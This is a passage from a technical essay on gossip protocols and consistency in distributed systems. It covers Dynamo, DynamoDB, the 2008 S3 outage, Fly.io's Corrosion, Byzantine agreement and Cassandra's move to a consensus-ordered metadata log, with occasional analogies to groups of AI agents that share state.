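A vector clock has the same structure but a different use. To let the count go down, the agents keep a second list for decreases and subtract its total from the first list's total.

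This counter can fall below zero. If two agents both see one unit of budget left and both spend it, the total becomes −1. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that a useful counter with a floor needs some synchronisation, if only occasionally. For example, the agents can agree in advance how much each may spend. Another option lets each node subtract only as much as it has added itself, but this may be too restrictive to be useful.

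**A set.** Sets can handle removals if each addition gets a unique tag. To remove an item, a node records as removed all the tags for it that the node has seen. Merging takes the union of the additions and the union of the removals, and an item is in the set if at least one of its tags is not on the removed list. With these rules, the lamp stays out of the cart:

```
            added                         removed    in the cart
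A's side    book #1, lamp #2              #2         book
B's side    book #1, lamp #2, mug #3      none       book, lamp, mug
merged      book #1, lamp #2, mug #3      #2         book, mug
```

If the customer had added a second lamp on B's side, that lamp would have had a new tag and survived the merge. Shapiro and colleagues prefer this behaviour for shopping carts. They also describe a simpler set in which a removal overrides any addition, so no one can ever add the item back. This simpler set would be safer for revoked permissions, as long as each new grant gets a new identifier.

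Both sets grow over time because they keep records of removals, which are as hard to discard safely as Xerox's death certificates. Some steps, like claiming a task, still need coordination. In an earlier cart design that Shapiro and colleagues cite, customers can add and remove items without coordination, but checking out requires it.

### How often the versions diverged

Over 24 hours, Amazon counted how many versions of a cart each request returned. Exactly one version came back in 99.94% of requests, two in 0.00057%, three in 0.00047% and four in 0.00009%. Recorded conflicts thus made up about 11 requests in a million. The figures don't account for the remaining 0.06% or so of requests, about fifty times as many as the recorded conflicts. The true conflict rate was therefore low, between one request in 88,000 and one in 1,700.

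DeCandia and colleagues attribute increases in the number of diverging versions to several clients writing at once rather than to failures. These clients were usually automated programs and rarely people. AI agents that edit shared notes are more like those programs than like shoppers, so they would probably produce conflicts more often. The paper gives no sign that a partition occurred that day, so the measurement doesn't show what happens during one.

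Over two years of use by Amazon's internal services, Dynamo returned successful responses without timing out for 99.9995% of requests and lost no data.

DeCandia and colleagues say that gossiping the full map of servers and keys works well for a couple of hundred servers but would be hard to extend to tens of thousands, because the map grows with the number of servers. If every exchange carried the whole map, going from 200 servers to 20,000 would multiply each server's traffic by 100 and the total by 10,000. Amazon made the map about a thousand times smaller by dividing the ring into fixed, equal parts instead of random ones. The engineers also suggested arranging the servers in a hierarchy.

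This limit applies to gossiping a full map. HashiCorp's SWIM-based tools run in much larger groups, but they mostly send recent changes, and their membership lists don't need to record where each piece of data is stored.

### DynamoDB is a different system

Amazon launched DynamoDB, its public database service, in 2012. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) write in *Amazon DynamoDB* that it shares most of Dynamo's name but "little of its architecture". Brooker (2022), an Amazon engineer, calls it "the other database called Dynamo" in *The DynamoDB paper*, a post about their paper.

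DynamoDB splits each table into parts and keeps three copies of each part in separate groups of data centres. The three copies elect a leader using Multi-Paxos, a consensus algorithm. The leader handles all writes, recording each one in a log and sending it to the other copies. A write succeeds once two of the three copies have stored it. Reads that need the latest value must also go through the leader, but any copy can answer a read if slightly old data is acceptable.

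In the split-cart example, only the side with two copies could accept changes. If the leader was on the other side, the majority would elect a new one and wait a couple of seconds for the old leader's term to expire. The customer could not have removed the lamp through A, but the lamp also could not have reappeared in the cart.

DynamoDB also replaces Dynamo's gossiped map with a central service that stores the location of every part, and another central service detects and replaces unhealthy servers. One feature resembles SWIM. Before a copy that has lost touch with the leader calls an election, it asks the other copies whether they can still reach the leader, and drops the attempt if they can. Elhemali and colleagues report that this check greatly reduced needless elections.

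The 2007 paper is therefore good evidence that gossip can maintain a map of a few hundred trusted servers, but it does not describe how DynamoDB works. DynamoDB's design also does not show that gossip failed. Elhemali and colleagues attribute the move away from Dynamo mainly to the work of running it, since each Amazon team had to operate its own installation and become expert in it. Amazon also wanted stronger consistency, which its SimpleDB database already offered.

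### How often networks split

Whether it is worth accepting conflicting writes depends on how often partitions happen and how long they last. In *The Network is Reliable*, Bailis and Kingsbury (2014) collected the evidence they could find, which they warn is scarce and mostly anecdotal.

The best figures on partitions come from a network of more than 200 routers that links sites across California. Over five years, researchers found more than 500 partitions that isolated part of it, or about two a week. Half of the partitions caused by software faults ended within 2.7 minutes, and half of those caused by hardware faults ended within 32 minutes. But the longest 5% of the hardware partitions lasted more than 3.7 days. One company with 100 to 200 machines at a commercial hosting provider reported five periods of partitions in 90 days.

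The evidence from within data centres is less direct. A study of several Microsoft data centres found an average of 40.8 link failures a day, with a median repair time of about five minutes. Most networks have spare paths, so a failed link does not necessarily cut anything off. Facebook's *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, which covers seven years of operation, notes that this redundancy hides many failures from the services using the network. In an earlier blog version of their survey, Kingsbury and Bailis write that engineers at major financial firms rarely, if ever, see partitions, because those firms spend heavily on preventing them.

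Even a short partition can do lasting damage if the software handles it badly. At the code-hosting company GitHub, a 90-second partition led pairs of file servers to mark each other as failed, and in some pairs both servers took control. When the network recovered, these servers shut each other down, and the repairs took five hours. Requiring a majority of servers to agree prevents two servers from taking control at once, but it can stop the service altogether. The alerting company PagerDuty ran its system across three sites, and in 2013 connection trouble left it without a majority, so it sent no alerts for 18 minutes, until the majority returned.

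Software pauses can also look like a partition. Kingsbury and Bailis describe database servers that paused for seconds or minutes to clear memory, so their peers declared them dead and elected a second leader. A language-model agent can also stop responding during a long step, so designers should expect such splits even on a reliable network, and more of them if the agents run at several providers.

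## When gossip spreads the fault: Amazon S3's 2008 outage and later cases

Dynamo's designers planned for servers that crash or lose contact. A different kind of fault took down Amazon S3, the company's file storage service, on 20 July 2008. S3's servers were gossiping false information about the state of the system, and many customers could not access their files for about eight hours.

### Eight hours on 20 July 2008

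S3 used gossip to track which servers had failed, so that it could route requests around them. When one server connected to another to handle a customer's request, the two first gossiped about the state of the system and only then passed on the request. If the gossip stalled, so did the request. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) gives the sequence, in Pacific time:

```
 8:40   error rates start to climb in every S3 data centre
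 8:50   very few requests succeed
        engineers reduce the load in several stages, with no effect
 9:41   engineers find that servers are having trouble communicating
10:32   they decide to stop all communication between servers and clear the state
11:05   communication has stopped and the state is clear
14:20   servers can communicate again, and request processing starts to come back
15:10   Europe is back to normal
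16:58   the United States is back to normal
```

Many servers were spending almost all their time gossiping, and an unusually large number failed partway through an exchange. The engineers took under two hours to decide on a fix and almost six and a half hours to carry it out. S3's European location recovered first because it had fewer servers.

A handful of messages, each with a single flipped bit, caused the outage. The messages were still readable, so servers accepted them, but the information in them was wrong. S3 used MD5 checksums to protect customers' files against such errors, but not these internal messages. *Amazon S3*, a 2009 talk by McHugh, one of the service's engineers, traced the corruption to one network card. The weaker checksum in TCP, the standard internet transport protocol, missed the flipped bits, and this was the only channel where S3 did not add its own checksum.

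A month earlier a faulty load balancer, a device that shares out incoming requests, had also corrupted data at S3. Miller (2008) reported in *Amazon S3 Issues* that it was in service from a Friday night to a Sunday morning and affected a small number of customers. Each fault came from one device, but the load balancer could damage only the requests that passed through it, while gossip copied the network card's errors to every data centre.

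Amazon added checksums to the state messages so that servers could log and reject corrupted ones. It also cut the amount of gossip about failed servers, set alarms on gossip rates and failures, and shortened the time needed to restore the system's state and restart. Only the checksums dealt with the flipped bits directly, but the other three changes would also help with a fault that no checksum can catch.

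### Why redundancy helps wrong messages too

In a group of a thousand nodes, push gossip delivers about seven copies of each message to the average node, so losing a few rarely matters. But a wrong message also arrives about seven times, and the basic loop doesn't check whether messages are true.

Redundancy also makes a wrong message hard to remove. If an operator clears it from 999 of the thousand nodes but the last one is still sending it, the message is back on every node in about 17 rounds. This is probably why Amazon had to stop all communication before clearing the state.

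The merge rule can prolong the damage from a flipped bit. Suppose each server numbers its status reports and the other servers keep the report with the highest number. One flipped bit can turn report 5 into report 1,048,581, and the other servers will then reject the next million genuine reports. Amazon did not disclose which part of its messages changed, so this is only one way a flipped bit could do lasting damage.

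Pat Helland, a former Amazon engineer, described an older form of the problem in Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* (2008). In the 1980s Tandem Computers ran important programs as pairs on two machines, so that one could take over if the other failed. Some pairs copied whole data structures across, including any corruption in them. The first machine crashed, and the second took over with the same bad data and crashed too. The pairs that sent only a short description of each change seemed the most resilient. Helland concluded that systems should send as little as possible between parts that are meant to fail separately.

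### Old news that looks new

Helland also wondered why S3's bad state did not die out on its own, which Amazon had not explained. An outage on 27 October 1980 on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, shows one way a bad message can circulate indefinitely. Rosen (1981) traced the cause in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*. The network's switching computers passed routing updates to all their neighbours instead of to random peers, but they too forwarded anything that looked newer than what they had.

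Updates carried numbers from 0 to 63, after which the numbering started again. One update therefore counted as later than another if it was ahead by at most 32, or behind by more than 32. A machine with failing memory sent out the same update under three numbers, 44, 40 and 8, each of which is the one before it with a single binary digit dropped:

```
44 (101100)   replaces   40     ahead by 4
40 (101000)   replaces    8     ahead by 32
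 8 (001000)   replaces   44     behind by 36, so the numbering must have restarted
```

Each version replaced another, so all three kept circulating through the network and used up the machines' processing time. Shapiro and colleagues require merge rules to be associative, but this one is not. Merging 8 with 40 and then with 44 gives 44, while merging 40 with 44 and then with 8 gives 8.

Two of the ARPANET's safeguards failed to stop the fault. Packets carried checksums, but a machine that had to resend an update rebuilt the packet from a table in memory that had no checksum. The network also limited each machine to a dozen new updates a minute, but the updates spreading the fault were copies of an old one, so the limit did not apply to them.

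Restarting machines one at a time failed, because their neighbours sent them the bad updates again. Rosen notes that restarting every machine at once would have fixed the problem instantly. Instead, the operators told each machine to ignore all updates from the one where the bad updates originated. They worked out how to do this within an hour, but needed several more hours to reach all the machines, because they could control them only through the failing network. To stop this particular loop from recurring, they changed "at most 32" to "less than 32".

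### Why Fly.io replaced consensus with gossip

Fly.io, a cloud company, runs customers' apps on about 800 of its own servers around the world. A request that arrives in Tokyo may have to go to an app in Sydney, so the proxy that forwards requests on each server needs a current map of what is running where.

Fly.io first kept this map in Consul, whose central servers had to reach consensus on every change. *A Foolish Consistency* reports that Consul traffic across Fly.io's servers exceeded 10 gigabits per second, partly because of a bug that made any change wake every waiting query, each of which then fetched all its data again. Distance also caused delays that no bug fix could remove, since an update from São Paulo takes about 260 milliseconds to reach Tokyo.

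Fly.io also had little need for consensus. Each of its servers is the authority on the apps it runs, so two servers almost never change the same record. In *Corrosion* (2025), its account of replacing Consul, the company says that guaranteeing agreement on these updates wasted time because they could not conflict. That argument would not apply to agents that can claim the same task, since their updates could conflict.

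The replacement, also called Corrosion, keeps a copy of the whole map in a database on every server. It uses SWIM to track the group's members and a CRDT to merge changes. In the talk *Fast Eventual Consistency*, Onyekwere, one of its engineers, explains that a server sends each change to nearby servers first and to others at random, and that each recipient passes it on a limited number of times. Servers also periodically compare versions and request whatever they are missing, a form of anti-entropy. Ninety-nine per cent of changes arrive in under a second.

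### One update reaches every proxy

On 1 September 2024 a customer's app started with a new configuration option, and Corrosion delivered the record to every server within seconds. The record was accurate and arrived intact, but it triggered a bug in the proxy, which tried to take a lock it already held and froze. Every proxy ran the same code, so they all froze, and no requests from the internet could reach any customer's app. Restarting the proxies helped only until they received another such update. The worst of the outage lasted about 40 minutes, and trouble recurred for roughly another hour, until engineers switched off the feature that produced these records.

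*Corrosion* attributes two other outages to the gossip system, but not that one. In one, an engineer added an optional column to a large table. The database software had to fill in a value for every row, and servers everywhere gossiped the results as if every app had changed at once. In the other, a security certificate for Consul expired while some of Fly.io's software still depended on it. Every server kept trying to reconnect, and each attempt wrote an update to Corrosion, until the traffic filled the company's network links. Engineers waited about four hours for the backlog to clear before they restored the database from a backup, which took half an hour.

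Onyekwere describes another flood like the ARPANET's. Each server kept a list of changes it had passed on, but if it failed to apply a change to its own database, it took that change off the list. The next copy looked new, so the server sent it out again, and the servers kept flooding one another with the same changes.

### What a checksum cannot catch

A checksum catches corruption in transit by showing whether a message arrived as the sender wrote it. If the message was already wrong when it was sent, the checksum still matches, so a false claim from a language-model agent would pass.

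In March 2026, according to Fly.io's *infra log*, an automated job brought back old records for regions the company had closed. These records listed some internet addresses as unassigned. Every message was intact, but routing software redirected the records to the regions that had taken over, where they deleted live assignments. Some apps temporarily lost the addresses they used for outgoing traffic.

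Fly.io can correct such errors because each server holds the correct record of its own apps. The company's *Self-healing machine state synchronization and service discovery* explains that a server used to publish only the detail that had changed. If an earlier message had gone missing, later ones built on a faulty record, and an app could be running normally while the proxies had no record of it. Now the server sends the app's full record after every change. Corrosion drops the parts that are already correct, so the extra gossip is negligible. The method requires an authority for each fact, and many things agents might gossip about, such as why a test fails, have none.

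### Defences and what they cost

Unlike a checksum, a digital signature lets any node check who wrote a statement and that nobody has altered it since. A Byzantine node therefore can't change other nodes' messages undetected as it forwards them, though it can still lie about itself. Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, in *On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment* (1999), list the drawbacks as distributing keys to every node, extra computation and having to assume that attackers cannot break the cryptography. The computation takes less time now, but someone still has to decide which keys belong to the group.

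They studied a defence that does without signatures. A node accepts an update only after receiving it from t different nodes, where fewer than t nodes are faulty, so the faulty ones can never push through a false update by themselves. The update has to start at t or more honest nodes. The price is speed, because news spreads slowly until the first few extra nodes have collected enough copies. If α nodes start with the update and the fan-out is F, then

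```
honest nodes that have accepted after k rounds  ≤  α · (1 + F/t)ᵏ
```

With a thousand nodes, ten starting nodes, a fan-out of one and t = 5, no protocol can finish in fewer than about 25 rounds. Choosing peers at random takes nearly 200 rounds by a rough calculation of the averages, compared with about 13 for ordinary push from the same ten nodes. Arranging the nodes in a tree is faster than choosing peers at random, but it concentrates traffic on the nodes at the root, which can become a bottleneck.

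This rule cannot spread a discovery that only one node has made. In the first example of the four agents, agent 1 alone finds that the library returns wrong dates, so no other agent could collect two reports of it. *Efficient update diffusion in Byzantine environments* (Malkhi, Rodeh and colleagues, 2001) also lets a node accept an update directly from its source, which solves the problem only if the source is honest. If a claim is easy to check, each agent would do better to rerun the test.

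A simpler defence is to reject implausible values. Apache Cassandra, a database that uses gossip, gives each node a generation number taken from its clock when it starts, and other nodes ignore a number more than a year ahead of the last one they saw for that node. This stops absurd values from spreading, but it can also shut out healthy nodes. In Cassandra's bug reports, one server restarted with a number about 421 days ahead of its old one, and the others rejected it. A machine that once started with its clock set to 1970 can be rejected in the same way after someone corrects the clock.

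Rate limits keep a flood of gossip from crowding out useful work if they cover forwarded copies as well as new messages. They also delay accurate news, especially when many servers fail at once and there is the most to report. S3's practice of gossiping before every request suggests also reserving some capacity for useful work, however much gossip is waiting.

Fly.io's main structural change was to split its map into a Corrosion cluster for each region, which holds full details, and a global cluster that records only which regions run each app. A bad record about one app should now freeze one region's proxies at worst. But a proxy no longer has a record of every copy of an app, so engineers had to rework how it balances load and sends requests to particular copies. The March 2026 error showed that faults can still cross between regions if software redirects records from one to another.

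The simplest fix, a watchdog that restarts a program when it stops responding, has the best evidence. After Fly.io added watchdogs, a Corrosion update in December 2024 triggered the same kind of bug in the proxies, and this time the disruption lasted less than ten minutes.

### How many faulty nodes agreement can tolerate

Rejecting false updates is easier than making a group agree on a decision. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3B + 1 members to reach agreement when B of them are Byzantine. A group of 100 can therefore tolerate 33 Byzantine members.

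The smallest case in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" has a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who receives the order "retreat" has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can split them. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem, because each loyal lieutenant can then follow the majority of three reports. Requiring only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, does not reduce the number of generals needed.

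Signed messages remove the one-third bound, because lieutenant 2 can no longer forge an order from the commander. The proof assumes that every message arrives and that a general can tell when one was never sent, and neither is certain on a real network. The bound also applies whatever caused the faults, so a single shared bug can exceed it, as happened when one froze all of Fly.io's proxies on 1 September 2024. Agents that all run the same model could likewise share one mistake.

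## Cassandra: gossip at hundreds of nodes, and its partial replacement

The developers of Apache Cassandra, an open-source database, are now replacing some of its gossip with consensus, the reverse of Fly.io's change. Like Dynamo, which influenced its design, Cassandra gossips a map of which nodes own which ranges of keys. Its nodes also gossip heartbeats and load figures. Some clusters have hundreds of nodes, and the project's public bug reports and design proposals describe in detail what went wrong at that size.

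### One exchange in three messages

Each node starts a round of gossip once a second. It contacts a random live node, according to *Gossiper*, a page on the Apache Cassandra wiki. Sometimes it also tries to contact an unreachable node, in case that node has come back, and sometimes a seed. Seeds are a few well-known nodes that, as in Dynamo, keep new nodes from forming separate groups.

For every node in the cluster, a Cassandra node stores a generation number, which changes only when that node restarts, and a list of entries such as its heartbeat, its load and its position on the ring. Each entry has a version number from a counter that only goes up while the node is running. In the wiki's example, node 1 contacts node 2 when their records look like this:

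```
                 node 1 holds                  node 2 holds
about node 1     version 325                   version 324
about node 2     version 61                    version 63
about node 3     generation 1259912238,        generation 1259812143,
                 version 5                     version 2142
about node 4     version 18                    nothing
```

The exchange then takes three messages:

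```
1 → 2    a digest: the generation and highest version held for every node
2 → 1    entries 62 and 63 about node 2
         a request for node 1 after version 324, and for all of nodes 3 and 4
1 → 2    entry 325 about node 1, and everything about nodes 3 and 4
```

Node 2's record about node 3 has a much higher version, 2142 against 5, but it is from an older generation. Node 3 has since restarted, which reset its counter, so node 2 replaces the whole record.

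This is push-pull gossip in which the digest lets nodes avoid sending most unneeded entries. If a node changes an entry twice between exchanges, the protocol guarantees only that the later value will spread. That is fine for a load figure, but a node joins the ring in several steps, and some of its peers may never receive the updates for the intermediate ones.

The first message in each gossip exchange has to include a short digest for every node. With 1,000 nodes each starting at least one exchange a second, the cluster sends at least a million digests per second.

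### A suspicion score in place of a time-out

A running node raises its heartbeat version every second, and the new version reaches the other nodes directly or through intermediaries. Cassandra infers which nodes are alive from these heartbeats instead of sending pings as SWIM does.

With a fixed time-out, every program that uses the detector has to accept the same balance between speed and accuracy. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) proposed a detector that instead outputs a score, which rises the longer a node stays silent, and each program picks its own threshold. In the paper's example, a master hands out jobs to workers. At a low score it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, at a higher one it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a very high one it removes the worker from its list. A planner that assigns tasks to AI agents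 could do the same, since holding back new work wastes much less effort than redoing old work.

They call the score φ (phi). It depends on how likely a live node would be to stay silent for a time t:

```
φ(t)  =  −log₁₀ P(a live node stays silent for longer than t)
```

A φ of 1 means a chance of one in ten, and a φ of 8 means one in 100 million. The original detector estimates this chance by fitting a normal curve to the recent gaps between heartbeats, using their mean and standard deviation. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, uses the same formula. Cassandra keeps only the mean gap μ and assumes that the gaps follow an exponential distribution, so the chance is e^(−t/μ) and

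```
φ(t)  =  t / (μ · ln 10)  ≈  0.434 · t/μ
```

If heartbeats arrive every second on average, ten seconds of silence gives a φ of 4.3. At the usual threshold of 8, Cassandra marks the node as down after 18.4 seconds. The original formula reacts much sooner and treats steady and erratic nodes differently:

| Heartbeats one second apart on average | Original formula reaches φ = 8 after | Cassandra's formula reaches φ = 8 after |
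|---|---|---|
| Steady (standard deviation 0.03 s) | 1.2 s | 18.4 s |
| Erratic (standard deviation 0.3 s) | 2.7 s | 18.4 s |

The blogger dipach (2026) points out in *gossip to tcm* that Cassandra is therefore slow to notice when a steady node crashes. The simpler formula may still be safer, because a two-second gap from the steady node is practically impossible on a normal curve, yet a program that pauses to clear its memory can easily cause one.

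The University of Illinois lecture slides *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra* give a detection time of 10 to 15 seconds in practice for a threshold of 5, and the formula gives 11.5 seconds.

Hayashibara and colleagues tested their detector for a week on a link between Japan and Switzerland, with nearly six million heartbeats. It performed about as well as earlier detectors that adapt their time-outs, so its advantage is flexibility. Cassandra gives up much of that flexibility by applying one threshold to the detector's score, which reduces it to "up" or "down".

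The score is also not a reliable probability. In a cluster of 500 nodes, each node monitors 499 others, so the cluster measures about 250,000 heartbeat gaps per second. If one gap in 100 million really exceeded the threshold, the cluster would raise a false alarm about every seven minutes. Heartbeats from healthy nodes are more regular than an exponential distribution assumes, so false alarms should be rarer than that in normal running. They should be much more common when something delays many heartbeats at once.

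The source code for Apache Cassandra 3.11.5 contains several safeguards. The detector averages the last 1,000 gaps but ignores any longer than two seconds, so a run of long gaps cannot raise the time-out above about 37 seconds. It also starts each new node's record with a two-second gap. An Apache Cassandra bug report describes nodes wrongly marking newly discovered ones as dead because φ was calculated from too few samples. A node that has paused for more than five seconds waits another five seconds before marking any other node as down. Like Lifeguard, this allows for the possibility that the checking node is at fault.

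Some users on cloud platforms still saw nodes flapping. Apache Cassandra's *Expose setting of phi in the FailureDetector* mentions a production deployment that raised the threshold to 10, which means waiting 23 seconds. It also expresses hesitation about making the threshold an official setting, because few users could explain the difference between 8 and 10.

Each node applies the formula to its own records, so two nodes can disagree for several seconds about whether a third is up. DataStax's *Failure detection and recovery* explains that Cassandra uses the result to avoid sending clients' requests to unreachable nodes. A single false alarm therefore does little harm, but large clusters produced many of them.

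### Live nodes declared dead

In *Scalability Bugs* (2017), Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues studied faults that appear only in large systems. After seeing repeated flapping in large Cassandra clusters, they collected 38 such faults from seven systems, including nine from Cassandra.

In CASSANDRA-3831, the first Cassandra bug in their account, a slow calculation delayed the handling of gossip. When a node leaves, it gossips the change, and every other node works out which key ranges will move. With N nodes and M changes, this took on the order of M·N³·log³N steps. Heartbeats therefore arrived late, φ passed the threshold, and nodes marked live peers as dead until the delayed messages came through.

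Doubling a cluster from 128 to 256 nodes multiplies N³·log³N by about 12. So a calculation that takes a tenth of a second in the smaller cluster would take more than a second in the larger one, longer than the interval between gossip rounds.

The developers reduced the calculation to M·N²·log²N steps, but the problem came back in new forms:

| Bug | Trigger | What delayed gossip | Flapping at 128 nodes in the tests |
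|---|---|---|---|
| 3831 | A node leaves | The range calculation | No |
| 3881 | Nodes join, each with many ring positions | The same calculation, over far more positions | Yes |
| 5456 | Nodes join | A lock that the calculation held | No |
| 6127 | More than 500 nodes start together | A separate calculation, used only for new clusters | Not tested |

Soon after the first fix, Cassandra began giving each machine many positions on the ring, for example 256. The number of steps in the calculation depends on the number of positions, so N became 256N and the work grew more than 65,000-fold. The developers had to redesign it.

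About a year later, the calculation and the gossip handling ran on separate threads, but the calculation still blocked gossip because both needed the table that describes the ring, and the calculation locked it for long periods. The developers fixed this by giving the calculation its own copy of the table, so that it could release the lock early.

A customer with more than 500 nodes reported bug 6127. Starting a large cluster from nothing runs code that is never used when a cluster grows gradually. The developers assigned to the bug had no cluster of that size, which delayed the fix. Across all 38 bugs, a fix took a month on average and five months at most.

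Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues reproduced the first three bugs with 32, 64, 128 and 256 nodes, and counted flaps, in which a node marks a live one as dead. Two of the three bugs caused no visible flapping at 128 nodes, so a test of Cassandra on a hundred machines would have missed both.

Few developers can rent hundreds of machines, so the researchers also built a way to run the whole test on one. A first run records the result and duration of each time-consuming calculation. Later runs pause for the same length of time and then return the recorded result. The flapping came close to what they saw in the full-size tests, and a run with 256 nodes took between 4 and 15 minutes. One machine could hold up to 512 nodes. Developers of AI agents could do the same by replaying recorded model replies with their original delays to test a large group cheaply. Each recording would cover only one course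 of events, because a model may answer differently when messages arrive in another order.

### Why the scaling proof missed it

Cassandra's developers adopted gossip and the accrual detector because the design scales well. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues explain that the design's model and proof left out the time a node needs to process a gossip message while the cluster is starting or changing size. In their tests, that time ranged from 0.001 to 4 seconds, depending on the input.

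The usual results for gossip have the same gap because they count rounds. A result such as "about nine rounds for a thousand nodes" gives a time in seconds only if nodes can handle each round's messages before the next round starts. If a heartbeat has to pass through five nodes that are each busy for four seconds, it arrives 20 seconds late, after its recipient has marked the sender as down. Cassandra's safeguard against local pauses may not help, because the detector can keep running on time while the messages it depends on wait in a queue.

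The developers working on bug 6127 tried and failed to calculate whether gossip would keep up. By then gossip also carried announcements about nodes joining and leaving, which the original design had not included, and the work each announcement triggered depended on code far from the gossip protocol. The slow loops in bug 6127 ran through more than 1,000 lines in nine functions.

Groups of AI agents could run into this much sooner. If a model takes 20 seconds to read each message before passing it on, nine rounds take three minutes.

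These bugs are weak evidence against gossip itself. Eleven of the 38 came from HDFS, a file system with a central master node, and fewer came from Cassandra. The bugs were collected by hand, though, so their counts don't show which design fails more often. Netflix was reportedly running tens of 500-node Cassandra clusters at the time of the study, so gossip could evidently support clusters of that size after the fixes.

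### Changes that arrive in different orders

Faster processing could not fix another group of problems, which came from inconsistent cluster metadata. This metadata includes the schema (the definitions of tables and data types) and the map of which nodes own which data. CEP-21, an accepted Apache Cassandra design proposal, attributes a significant proportion of the problems operators and users have had to these inconsistencies.

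Suppose nodes A, B and C hold copies of a range of keys, and a read or write succeeds once two of the three have answered. Node X now joins and takes over A's copy. The nodes that handle clients' requests, called coordinators, receive this news at different times:

```
coordinator 1, without the news:   writes to A, B, C      A and B confirm
coordinator 2, with the news:      reads from B, C, X     C and X answer with the old value
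```

Both coordinators report success, but the read misses the write because their majorities come from different sets of three nodes. Once A gives up the range, B has the only copy of the new value, and if B fails the write may be lost for good. According to the proposal, the temporary form of this error "likely goes unnoticed on a regular basis". Gossip sets no limit on how far the two coordinators' maps can differ. To reduce the danger, Cassandra waits a fixed time during changes, and operators must ensure that changes to overlapping ranges never run at the same time.

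Schema changes can conflict too. One administrator creates a table that uses a custom data type, while another, connected to a different node, deletes the type because no table appears to use it. Each node accepts its own change because it has no record of the other. The next time the nodes restart, they fail because the table refers to a type that no longer exists. An agent makes the same kind of inference when it concludes that a task is unclaimed because it has seen no claim.

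The same thing happens when two nodes create a table with the same name, often because a client retried its request. Each node gives the table a different internal identifier. The repair is manual, requires at least restarting machines, and often means discarding the data in one of the tables. CEP-21 reports frequent encounters with this problem.

Keeping the change with the later timestamp does not resolve the conflict, because both changes were valid when the nodes accepted them. The cluster needs to put the changes in one order and check each one against the earlier ones. It should refuse to delete the type if the new table comes first, and refuse to create the table if the deletion comes first.

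### A log ordered by consensus

CEP-21 gives that job to a small group of the cluster's own nodes, the Cluster Metadata Service. The proposal gives the example of five members for a cluster of up to 100 nodes and ten for anything larger. To change the map or the schema, a node submits the change to a member, which checks it against everything already in the log. If the change is valid, the members use the Paxos consensus algorithm to add it to the log under the next number, called an epoch. If another change gets that number first, the member checks the request again before retrying.

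An agreed order does not make every node up to date, since news of each entry still takes time to spread. The developers therefore split a change of ownership into steps:

| Epoch | Change | Nodes that serve reads | Nodes that take writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Split the range at X's position | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 101 | X starts taking writes, then copies the existing data | A, B, C | A, B, C, X |
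| 102 | X replaces A for reads | B, C, X | A, B, C, X |
| 103 | A stops taking writes | B, C, X | B, C, X |

A write at epoch 101 or 102 can miss only one of its four nodes, so any two nodes that answer a read in the same epoch or a neighbouring one include at least one with the new value. This doesn't hold for coordinators two epochs apart. A write at epoch 100 can go to A and B while a read at epoch 102 goes to C and X, so the read can miss the new value.

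To close this gap, the service starts each step only after a majority of the old and new owners, here three of A, B, C and X, have confirmed the previous one. By the time epoch 102 exists, at most one of A, B and C can still lack epoch 101. A coordinator still at epoch 100 therefore cannot get two replies from them without contacting a node that has epoch 101.

Every message between nodes carries the sender's epoch, so the coordinator can tell from the reply that it is behind. It can fetch the missing log entries from any node that has them, because entries never change. It then checks whether the nodes that replied are still enough. If they are not, the client gets an error and can try again, whereas under gossip the coordinator would have reported success.

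The developers experimented with a formal specification to prove part of this design correct, but left it out of the proposal because it took too long to maintain and would not have guaranteed that the finished software was correct. They planned instead to run simulations that check every possible pair of read and write majorities for overlap, and to test the real code with random workloads. Given the history of the range calculation, testing the code itself seems the right priority.

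### What gossip keeps

Gossip still supplies the failure detector and carries short-lived information, such as each node's load and whether it is ready for clients' requests. If one of these values arrives late, a request may go to a busy node, but no data is lost. Each node issues only the values that describe itself, so two nodes never issue competing versions. Fly.io relied on the same property when it moved its map of apps to gossip.

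CEP-21 also separates failure detection from ownership. Under the old system, if a new node dies while joining, each of the other nodes independently removes it after a period of silence, which often repairs the cluster without anyone's help. Under the new system, a node's view of which nodes are alive must never change the log, because a single node that lost contact with the new node could otherwise reverse the join. An operator, or an outside system that can see the whole cluster, has to cancel it.

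If a majority of the log's members fail, the cluster cannot accept changes to its map or schema until they return or an operator uses a manual override. The override can replace the metadata on every node, and the proposal describes using it as highly risky.

### Still waiting for Cassandra 6.0

Cassandra 6.0 is due to bring the new log into general use, but the project had not released that version by late October 2026. On 28 October, IMDEA Software Institute's *IMDEA Software Co-Designs and Verifies Accord, Apache Cassandra 6.0's New Transaction Engine* (2026) still called it the "upcoming release". The first alpha came out in April, according to a mailing-list message from Apache Cassandra (2026), and Apache Cassandra's announcement limits it to development and testing. AxonOps' *Apache Cassandra Release Notes* lists version 5.0.9, from August 2026, as current. An unofficial preview by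 pmcfadin, *What's New in Apache Cassandra 6.0*, names the ordered log as a headline feature.

Clusters on the current stable version therefore still spread ownership by gossip, and so far the case for the replacement rests on its design and tests. The programme that Apache Cassandra (2026) published for its October conference describes a proposal that builds on the replacement. It would move data between nodes in small steps that can resume after an interruption, which is feasible because the log orders every change of ownership. In the same programme, an Apple engineer says that Cassandra's roots in Dynamo left it with trade-offs that users often found unfamiliar, and that it is becoming "a normal database".

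Version 6.0 will also include Accord, a consensus protocol for transactions that span several pieces of data. IMDEA researchers proved the protocol correct by hand, then used AI to turn the proof into a form that the proof assistant Lean can check. The conference programme also lists a talk about bugs in Accord's recovery logic that can occur under specific failures and that ordinary random testing cannot feasibly find. Replacing gossip with consensus moves some risk into code that is harder to get right.

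### ScyllaDB's quorum

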